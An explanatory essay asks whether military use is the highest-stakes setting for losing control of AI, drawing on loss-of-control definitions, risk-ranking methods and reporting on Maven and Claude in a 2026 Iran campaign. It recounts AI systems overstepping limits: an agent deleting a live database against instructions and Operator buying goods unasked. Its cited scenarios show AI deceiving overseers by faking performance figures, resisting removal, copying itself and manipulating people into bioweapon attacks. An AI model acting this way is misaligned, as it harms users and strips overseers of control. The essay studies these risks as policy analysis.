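# Is military deployment the highest-stakes setting for losing control of AI?

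## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

Losing control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut it down. Researchers and officials disagree about where this would matter most. Some point to armed forces, where a system may be connected to weapons, nuclear forces or the networks that direct them. Others reply that armed forces are hierarchical and conservative and test extensively, and that the most important risks come from the civilian companies that build the strongest models, or from the spread of AI through the whole economy.

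This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "losing control" means. Someone who counts only a permanent, worldwide loss will rank those settings differently from someone who counts every machine that ignores an order, and the leading definitions differ on this point.

### Two definitions and a deleted database

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control, one of its four specified systemic risks, as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The document is the safety chapter of a voluntary rulebook for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task.

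The main alternative definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with input from over 100 experts. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the January 2025 edition instead ended with "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept the older wording.

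Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the European definition and the older international one to a real incident. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf) deleted the entire database behind a live product, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading, the European definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The older international definition does not, because people easily regained control. The 2026 rewording of the international definition also excludes the case, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

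Stix and colleagues think the literal reading is wrong, for two reasons. First, the European drafters classed loss of control as a systemic risk, which by their own test must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale, and a single lost database meets neither condition. Second, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, and none of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found describes an event that small. The first reason is stronger, because the second mostly reflects what people choose to write scenarios about, and few would write one about a lost database. Definitions this broad also exist outside Europe. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal begins its definition with a system that behaves contrary to the instructions of its designers or operators, which fits the coding agent.

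The 2026 rewording did make clear that a loss of control counts even when recovery is possible but extremely hard. Stix and colleagues had complained that the phrase "no clear path" left this open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for how to respond to such events, bases its whole framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because responders can regain control only in the first case.

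The international definition still excludes one kind of military accident. Suppose an automated missile battery misreads its radar and fires on an airliner, and its crew switch it off a minute later. Even if the shot starts a war, the definition does not cover the accident, because the crew easily regained control of the battery.

Defence officials also used the phrase "loss of control" long before AI researchers did. Stix and colleagues looked at how other safety-critical fields use it and found US defence documents in which it can mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, a mishap in air combat, or interference with command and control. A general and an AI researcher may well agree that loss of control is the danger but have different events in mind.

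### Three degrees

Neither definition separates small events from large ones clearly enough for policy, so Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. They classify events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the system and the harm it has started), using money as a rough measure of both.

Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but that people can easily contain. The deleted database is one example. Another is when OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods without asking, after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

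Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually contain it, perhaps at enormous expense. Stix and colleagues include here a scenario by the researchers Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, people take systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. In Stix and colleagues' own example, which is more military, an AI system escalates a conflict until two sides are bombing each other.

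Strict loss of control is total and permanent, with human extinction as the plainest case.

The missile battery fits this scheme better than it fits the international definition. Persistence includes how hard it is to stop the harmful process as well as the machine, so a shot that sets off weeks of bombardment could count as bounded loss of control even though the battery has been off since the first minute.

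The scheme's boundaries are inexact, as its authors admit. They also admit that severity and persistence may not rise together, and they leave that problem to later research, yet strict loss of control requires the maximum of both. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for a world in which people can never regain control but which stops short of extinction or even catastrophe. Such a world would be permanent without being maximally severe, so it does not clearly fit any of the three degrees.

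Stix and colleagues also do not count deviation as loss of control, though they accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. In 2025 they knew of no real event more serious than a deviation. Bengio and colleagues judged in July 2026 that AI systems were still not capable enough for loss of control, but that evidence of the relevant abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out cyberattacks, was growing. Experts disagree sharply about how likely the larger events are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some consider them implausible, while others consider them plausible enough to pose a risk of extinction.

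The degrees measure the outcome, which depends heavily on where the system was deployed. If an agent ignores an instruction to leave a start-up's database alone, that is a deviation, but the same disobedience in the software that balances a national power grid could be a more severe degree of loss of control.

### Misalignment and malfunction

There are two broad ways for a system to end up doing what nobody wanted. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a malfunction it fails through error or defect, with no unintended aim behind the failure. (Stix and colleagues use "malfunction" as the umbrella for both and call the second kind "pure malfunction", which can confuse a reader who moves between sources.)

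Misalignment can arise when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no more accurate. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

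Stix and colleagues illustrate malfunction with an odd discovery about GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. When asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, one of the models explained the word "distribute". This doesn't suggest that the model had a goal, because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it.

The two causes are hard to separate in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most alignment research counts a system as aligned if it behaves as intended. By that standard, the agent that wiped the database was misaligned, but its behaviour does not show whether it had the wrong goals or made a stupid mistake.

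Still, the difference between misalignment and malfunction affects which settings seem most dangerous. A misaligned system may hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, which would make a loss of control last. A malfunctioning system usually has no reason to resist its operators, so it does the most damage where a single error is disastrous. Malfunction alone can therefore justify worrying about weapons, while the worry about labs that build the strongest models depends much more on misalignment.

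Stix and colleagues argue that giving a highly capable AI system enough access and authority to cause a loss of control is always "a roll of the dice". Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that the system would never malfunction during its years of service. That seems right, but nobody can prove it of aircraft or dams either, and people build them anyway because they know roughly how often they fail. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much harm it would do, and Stix and colleagues say they do not estimate how likely any scenario is.

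### What does not count

Harm that people intended is not loss of control. If a commander picks a house and a drone destroys it, the drone was under control, even if the order was unlawful. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, that is misuse. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also lists loss of control as a separate systemic risk from harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

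Some cases are hard to classify. A person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that humans should have less control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as one possible route to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues add that people may choose to release highly independent agents, though they may not intend what follows, and point to projects in which agents already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Another hard case is an enemy hijacking a weapon, because its owners lose control of it but the enemy gains control. This does not count under the international definition, which requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control.

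In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writers never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. This is useful for thinking about armed forces. A gun crew can lose control of its weapon while the navy keeps control of the battle, and a government might keep the power to switch off every machine it owns but lose the ability to steer the war. But the definition is broad. By their account, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything like superintelligence, so the definition does little to identify which AI deployments deserve alarm.

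The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people's control gradually erodes as they come to depend on AI for decisions. Its definition and main discussion concern the active kind. Bengio and colleagues include the gradual kind among the ways people might lose control.

### Four settings and some vocabulary

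A setting is the combination of what people use an AI system for and where they use it. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that scans and transliterates old documents in a military archive with one used in a military targeting system, and only the targeting system counts as high-stakes. "The military" as a whole is therefore too broad a category for judging the stakes, as is any other sector.

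Four broad settings are candidates for the most dangerous: armed forces; frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models; critical infrastructure, such as power, water, finance and communications, whose failure would cripple a country; and the wider economy. Stix and colleagues name three of them as high-stakes, with AI research and development standing in for the labs. They give little support for these choices. For the military and infrastructure, they offer two concrete scenarios each and cite existing official concern. They include AI research because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it. They leave out the wider economy because they treat the gradual disempowerment of humanity as outside their scope.

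An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, does this in its automatic mode, when it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. Its software is very different from a general-purpose model, so a Phalanx that fired on a friendly aircraft would not meet the wording of either the European or the international definition. A decision-support system, such as the Maven Smart System that US forces use to combine sensor feeds and flag possible targets, only makes recommendations, and a person formally decides. A human in the loop is a person who must approve each consequential action, such as the crew member who must authorise every missile a remotely piloted aircraft fires. A decision-support system formally keeps a human in the loop, but that does not establish how much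 the person really decides.

On the civilian side, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, is an example, and Bengio and colleagues single it out for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Few companies build such models. In a statement in the *AI Act Documents*, the European Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules on systemic risk.

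Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release. Frontier developers now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the human operators may struggle to understand or verify this oversight. Incidents at AI companies in 2026 made that worry much more concrete. Because of this risk, a lab can be a candidate for the most dangerous setting even before it has sold a product.

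## How can settings be ranked by what is at stake?

People often call one setting the highest-stakes without saying what measure they are using. They may mean the setting where a single failure could do the most damage, which is a worst-case ranking. They may mean the setting with the most expected harm, which is the total damage from all possible failures, each weighted by its likelihood. Or they may mean the setting where extra effort, such as one more safety researcher or another million dollars, would do the most good.

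Settings can rank differently by worst case, by expected harm, and by how much harm extra spending would prevent. In transport, aviation ranks first by worst case, because a plane crash can kill hundreds of people and a car crash rarely kills more than a few. Roads rank first by expected harm, because road crashes kill far more people each year. A government with a small sum to spend might still save the most lives at railway crossings, if a cheap barrier would prevent most of the deaths there.

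### One number or many

Engineers usually compute expected harm by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online engineering textbook, explains that the probability is generally per year and the damage often in money, so the result is in euros per year. This puts frequent small accidents and rare huge ones on one scale, but it also hides the difference between them, since one death every year and a million deaths once in a million years both average one death per year.

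Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat risk as a set of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes it by the whole probability distribution of outcomes, but notes that "risk" can also mean only the probability that a system fails in a given period. An officer may call the risk low because a weapon rarely malfunctions, while a researcher calls it high because one malfunction could start a war. The two may still agree on every fact.

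Ranking settings by loss-of-control risk takes more detail than expected deaths, because many people do not think that equal numbers of expected deaths are equally bad. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, so someone might worry more about a tiny chance of strict loss of control than about a near-certain series of small wars with the same expected deaths.

Ranking settings by where more effort would help most also requires knowing, for example, how much a given measure would reduce the harm and how many people already work on it. The setting with the highest expected harm can still be a poor place to spend money if nobody knows how to make it safer.

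### Where people lose control and where the harm lands

Anyone ranking settings also has to decide whether to rank the places where people lose control or the places where the damage occurs. Sometimes these are the same, as in one of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios. An AI system with a role in military coordination misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. China responds, both sides mobilise AI-directed forces, and skirmishes become common. The armed forces lose control, and the harm comes from their own weapons.

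In a scenario by the researchers Barnett and Gillen, people lose control of an AI system far from where the resulting deaths occur. The system takes over the data centre where its developers are training it and fakes its performance figures so that they suspect nothing. It then finds security holes, copies itself to data centres around the world, and manipulates terrorist groups into releasing biological weapons.

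Stix and colleagues classify scenarios by outcome. They put *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, under human extinction, because its AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and then uses drones on the survivors. They also cite it as evidence that the military is a high-stakes setting, since an AI system in the story has a military role. Both labels are fair, but a count of scenarios by outcome would not show that the military was involved.

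*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an engineering method of accident analysis, distinguishes losing control of a control system that has AI as one component from losing control of a frontier model in general. Its case studies concern the first. Harm can therefore reach a power grid or a weapon either because people lose control of a model they installed there or because a model that escaped control elsewhere gains access.

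Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a loss of control may be most likely to begin in labs but do the most damage when it involves weapons. Anyone adding up the harm needs to assign each death to one setting, or they will count deaths twice when an escaped lab model fires a missile.

### Criticality, access and permissions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the most prominent criteria for comparing settings. According to the report, severe loss of control would require an AI system to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. A ranking of settings mostly concerns the environment, for which the report lists three factors.

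Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI system interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms are highly critical.

Access means the resources and channels through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, cloud computing or other software it can use. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to create new computing resources or copy its own model elsewhere, which a customer service chatbot can't do.

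Permissions are the actions a system is authorized to take, such as running code or making payments. Access and permissions can exist separately. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but has no permission to publish any. Another system might have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

Bengio and colleagues took these factors from Stix and colleagues' work, and Charlotte Stix belonged to the Bengio team's writing group. The agreement between the two teams shows that a larger group found the scheme useful, but it isn't independent confirmation.

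The factors explain why a targeting system is high-stakes and a transcription tool in a military archive is not. But the archive tool's status depends on what it is connected to. Stix and colleagues ask, in their checklist for deployers, whether a setting becomes high-stakes because of the access or permissions that come with it. By that test, an archive tool that can run code on the same network as operational systems should be reassessed.

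They also describe a setting as high-stakes when a malfunction would foreseeably have severe effects, and when features such as complexity and little time to respond would make it likely to set off further failures, an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. They do not claim that malfunctions are more likely in such settings. Their list of critical infrastructure, the military and AI research and development therefore ranks settings by damage, and is closer to a worst-case ranking than to one based on expected harm. They take this furthest with nuclear weapons, arguing that nobody should give an AI system direct control of them, whatever the benefits or safeguards. That is easy to accept for nuclear weapons but harder to apply to electricity grids, where an AI system might also prevent blackouts, so a judgment about grids has to take probabilities into account.

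The criteria have two other problems. First, sector boundaries depend partly on how governments classify industries. The US government counts the defence industrial base as critical infrastructure, but the EU's list of highly critical sectors does not include it, so a disaster in an automated missile factory could count as an infrastructure failure in the US and a military one in the EU. Second, the factors have no weights. Decision-support software for targeting has high criticality but few permissions, because a person formally makes the decision. A coding agent inside a frontier lab may have wide access and permissions but low criticality, because nobody loses power or water if the lab's computers stop. The criteria work well for comparing two versions of one deployment, but they don't determine which of these two very different systems is more dangerous.

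### Counting and costing scenarios

Stix and colleagues studied what kinds of event researchers have in mind when they write about loss of control. They began with 130 works and looked for passages that explained in causal detail how an outcome came about. A passage could be a story or an argument, such as the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument from five premises that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100. The team found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and 12 of those had outcomes specific enough to estimate an economic cost.

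They then converted the costs into scores from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. The formula gives their estimates the following scores.

| Outcome | Scenarios | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |
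| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $120 trillion and $14.4 trillion | 96 and 89 |
| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | $13.3 trillion and $2.26 trillion | 89 and 84 |
| War | 1 | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Human manipulation | 1 | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion | 64 |

Stix and colleagues put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This corresponds to a score of 62, which is 100 times the logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.146) divided by the logarithm of 5.5 × 10^14 (14.740). The $1.4 billion is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The assessment's threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million,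 which would put the boundary at 54.

The scores make large differences look small. War scores only 14 points below extinction, but the estimated cost of extinction is about a hundred times that of war.

Some of the estimates are also very rough. The war figure is the average of two estimates for a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Both count lost trade but leave out the direct costs of the fighting, which is partly why war ranks below an infrastructure failure. For the more expensive infrastructure scenario, Stix and colleagues estimated what Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States with the force it had where it landed.

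Money is also a poor measure of deaths. Stix and colleagues' pandemic estimate of $120 trillion values each life at $50,000, following a book by the judge Richard Posner. At that value, an AI targeting error that killed 10,000 people would cost $500 million and score 59. That is below the boundary, so on money alone it would be a deviation, the same category as an agent that buys groceries without asking. Stix and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but they accept that money may not be the best proxy and suggest that later researchers could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead.

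The counts in the table are not probabilities either. They reflect what authors chose to write about and what Stix and colleagues could put a price on. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but this doesn't mean that a third of real losses of control would. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to price. Half of the 12 scenarios come from just two works, one by Kalra and Boudreaux and one by Critch and Russell, so a single additional essay about war could have doubled the number of war scenarios without making war any more likely.

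A further problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for each scenario's severity and its persistence, the two axes of their graph. All 12 points therefore fall on a diagonal line, and the graph contains no more information than a ranked list. They argue that harm usually costs more the longer it takes to stop, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. This is reasonable as a general pattern, but it has important exceptions. A missile system could kill thousands of people in a minute before its crew switched it off. A model that had copied itself to servers nobody could find, but had not yet done anything with them, might be impossible to remove despite having caused almost no economic damage. Many safety researchers would find the second event more alarming, yet its score would be close to zero.

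### An example with invented numbers

The three rankings are easier to compare with numbers attached. All the numbers here are invented, because no good estimates exist. The expected deaths per year in each setting are

systems × yearly chance of a control failure × chance that containment fails × deaths if it does

| Setting | Systems | Yearly chance of a control failure, per system | Chance that containment fails | Deaths if containment fails | Expected deaths per year |
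|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military targeting | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear warning | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Infrastructure | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Frontier labs | 5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 100 million | 100,000 |

Nuclear warning ranks first by worst case, followed by labs, targeting and infrastructure. The order reverses when the settings are ranked by their yearly chance of an uncontained failure. Infrastructure would have one every two years on average, targeting one every ten years, labs one every thousand years and nuclear warning one every million years. Labs rank far above the other settings by expected harm, while targeting and nuclear warning tie despite very different worst cases and failure rates.

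The labs' lead depends on the 0.001 in their third column of figures, the chance that containment fails. If that chance were 0.00002, the labs' expected deaths would fall to 2,000 a year, the same as the two military rows combined. Nobody has measured this chance or can tell from experience which figure is closer to the truth. The nuclear row has the same weakness. If the chance of failing to contain a false warning were 0.1 instead of 0.001, that row's expected deaths would rise to 100,000 a year, equal to the labs' current figure.

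If the aim is to minimise expected harm, leaving labs out of the ranking until better evidence arrives would be a mistake, because even a small chance that the high figure is correct adds a lot to their expected harm. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the true figure is 0.001, and that otherwise containment never fails. The average is then 0.00002, which ties labs with the military rows. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected harm from labs is five times as high. One objection is that this reasoning lets anyone with a frightening enough story dominate the ranking, since the deaths in the story can always grow faster than its credibility shrinks. A worst-case ranking is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it ignores credibility entirely.

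The formula at least helps identify where people disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts dismiss catastrophic loss of control because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the labs' row, the first group would enter a lower chance of a control failure or fewer deaths that it could cause, and the second would enter a lower chance that containment fails. This fits Kaplan and Garrick's point in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* that risk depends on people's knowledge and ignorance as well as their actions.

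The formula is too simple in other ways. It gives one number for deaths where a real analysis would use a range, and it treats the systems in each row as failing independently. If all 100 targeting systems ran the same software, one flaw could make them all fail in the same week. The average number of failures per year would not change, but people would have to contain all the failures at once, which would probably be much harder than containing them one at a time.

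With a few more invented numbers, the example can also rank settings by how much harm the next unit of effort would prevent. Suppose that $10 million would reduce the chance that containment fails by half in infrastructure, by a fifth in military targeting, by a tenth in nuclear warning, and by only a thousandth at the labs, where nobody is sure what to do. The money would prevent 250 expected deaths a year in infrastructure, 200 in targeting, and 100 in each of the other two settings. Infrastructure now ranks first, although it ranked last by both worst case and expected harm. But if researchers found a way to reduce the chance of failure at the labs by even 1 per cent for the same $10 million, that would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the labs would rank first again.

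## What makes weapons and war different from other uses of AI?

The case for ranking military deployment as the highest-stakes setting is that war makes control failures more likely, harder to contain, and deadlier. Several separate mechanisms could produce these effects, and some have much better evidence than others.

### How war breaks control

Chin and colleagues describe staying in control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, repeated until the goal is reached. In war, an enemy tries to break all three functions, whereas civilian systems usually lose one of them by accident.

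In most uses of AI, people cope with unreliable software by letting it act, noticing its mistakes and fixing them. Engineers can often restore a deleted database from a backup, for example. But if a targeting system labels a bus as a missile launcher and a crew fires on it, they can't undo the strike. People have to catch the mistake before the crew fires, so preventing such errors depends on how good the checks are and how much time people have for them. Surgical robots and self-driving cars can also cause irreversible harm, but few people are trying to make them fail, whereas in war the enemy is.

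An enemy can attack a system through its inputs. Serbian forces did this to human pilots in 1999, when they built dummy tanks and bridges for NATO aircraft to bomb. Decoys can also fool software that recognises tanks, and so can a real launcher disguised as a lorry. A system that makes one error in a thousand during testing may not do as well in battle, because the enemy will look for conditions in which it does much worse. Capturing a drone makes those conditions easier to find, because the enemy can study its software.

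Even without deception, combat often differs from a model's training data. Smoke, damage and improvised camouflage change how vehicles look, and there may be few pictures of the enemy's newest equipment. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that military exercises can overstate how ready a system is, because they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent. Fast deployment also leaves little time to test systems against jamming, which drowns out signals, or spoofing, which fakes them.

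Language models have a similar weakness, because they can give a fluent answer when they lack the facts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Military software can give a model documents to work from, so the error rate in practice could be far lower, but any coordinates the model invented would look as precise as real ones.

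An enemy can also cut the link between a weapon and its operator. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio signal must abandon its mission or continue alone. In Ukraine, both sides jam drones so heavily that developers have built some that can finish an attack after the signal drops. Better jamming gives militaries a stronger reason to let weapons act alone, and nobody can call such a weapon back while the jamming lasts. This loss of control is usually short, though, because a small drone runs out of power within minutes or hours.

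Opposing AI systems could also escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening, if each treats the other's moves as a reason to act. Neither side can test in advance how the systems will interact, because each keeps its own secret, and neither can switch off both. Most of the support for this mechanism comes from scenarios, with little evidence from real wars.

The last mechanism, the pressure that tempo puts on human approval, has the most evidence. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, describe it in three steps. Sensors and autonomous systems produce more decisions, and more complicated ones. The people who must approve them become a bottleneck, and any delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. They then improvise, and may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change its settings without permission so that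 fewer decisions reach them. A person still formally approves every strike, but the machine has in effect made many of the choices.

Hill and Gerras illustrate this with Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the approvals were less careless, but the problem remains, because a commander who accepts a confidence level for a whole class of targets makes one decision in place of thousands. This is the bundling that Hill and Gerras describe.

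They do not conclude that armies should slow down. They think machines will probably make lethal decisions without people eventually, and that an AI designed to be sensitive to human life might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer with an AI assistant. So someone can accept their account of how approval fails and still disagree with them about the remedy.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

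The 2026 US campaign against Iran is the most detailed public example of a general-purpose AI model being used close to lethal force. The model, Anthropic's Claude, was used inside the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around possible targets, and analysts review the labels. The user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Language models such as Claude, which were added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

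The war began on 28 February, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many, and they credit the Washington Post's 4 March report on the campaign. But The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises the report differently. In its summary, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, and 1,000 is the number the military struck. If so, Kane and Chaudhry's figure is the number of targets struck, not the number Claude generated.

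Reports also differ on what Claude did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes part of this, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. It says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate Maven's other models, many of which are older than any chatbot. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a model that combines and ranks the output of other programs affects which targets a commander sees first, even if it never proposes one itself.

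According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still required people to select every target. In Joshi's account of the process, a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot".

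Software was nevertheless involved in several of these steps. The Decoder cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. None of these accounts describes Claude launching a weapon, and as far as they show, it could only make recommendations. A user could still go from a recommendation to a strike order on the same screen.

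The pace makes it hard to know how carefully people reviewed each target before approving it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and staff had presumably prepared many targets before the war. The time available for each target also depends on staffing. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people worked through 1,000 targets for 24 hours straight, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it would get 48 hours. Central Command's real staffing was surely different, but the same software can support careful review or perfunctory approval, depending on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to strike more of them.

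The military's use of Maven also grew quickly. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives Pentagon figures of 13,000 targets in 38 days and an 89 per cent month-to-month rise in use of Maven on classified networks. By September, every US combatant command used Maven and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

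Claude also proved hard to remove. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, yet Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that the military used it in the attack within hours of the order. CSIS notes that the order allowed six months for the change, and nobody had lost the ability to switch Claude off. Still, the episode shows that a government can depend on a system so much that shutting it down at once would be disruptive, especially during a war.

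### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, and other reports put it at 175 or more. Most of the dead were children.

The site had once belonged to a military base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports, citing Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, that satellite images had shown a separating wall, separate entrances and a playground for years, and that an analyst had noted some of the changes by 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

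According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also relies on Bloomberg, officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

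This does not establish that AI caused the strike. Klare notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that officials in March blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role unresolved. People also made such mistakes before modern AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on outdated maps.

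Minab was not a loss of control under any major definition either, because Central Command could direct Maven and switch it off throughout. It better supports the narrower claim that human approval may not catch an error when staff assume the software has already checked. If the officials' account is right, a slower campaign would have given people more chances to look at a recent picture of the site.

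### Do soldiers defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Most research on it has studied civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an identical 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

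Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After their first answer, in most rounds, they received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

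Cadets switched to the wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592) for the public. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time, about twice the unadjusted figure, and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

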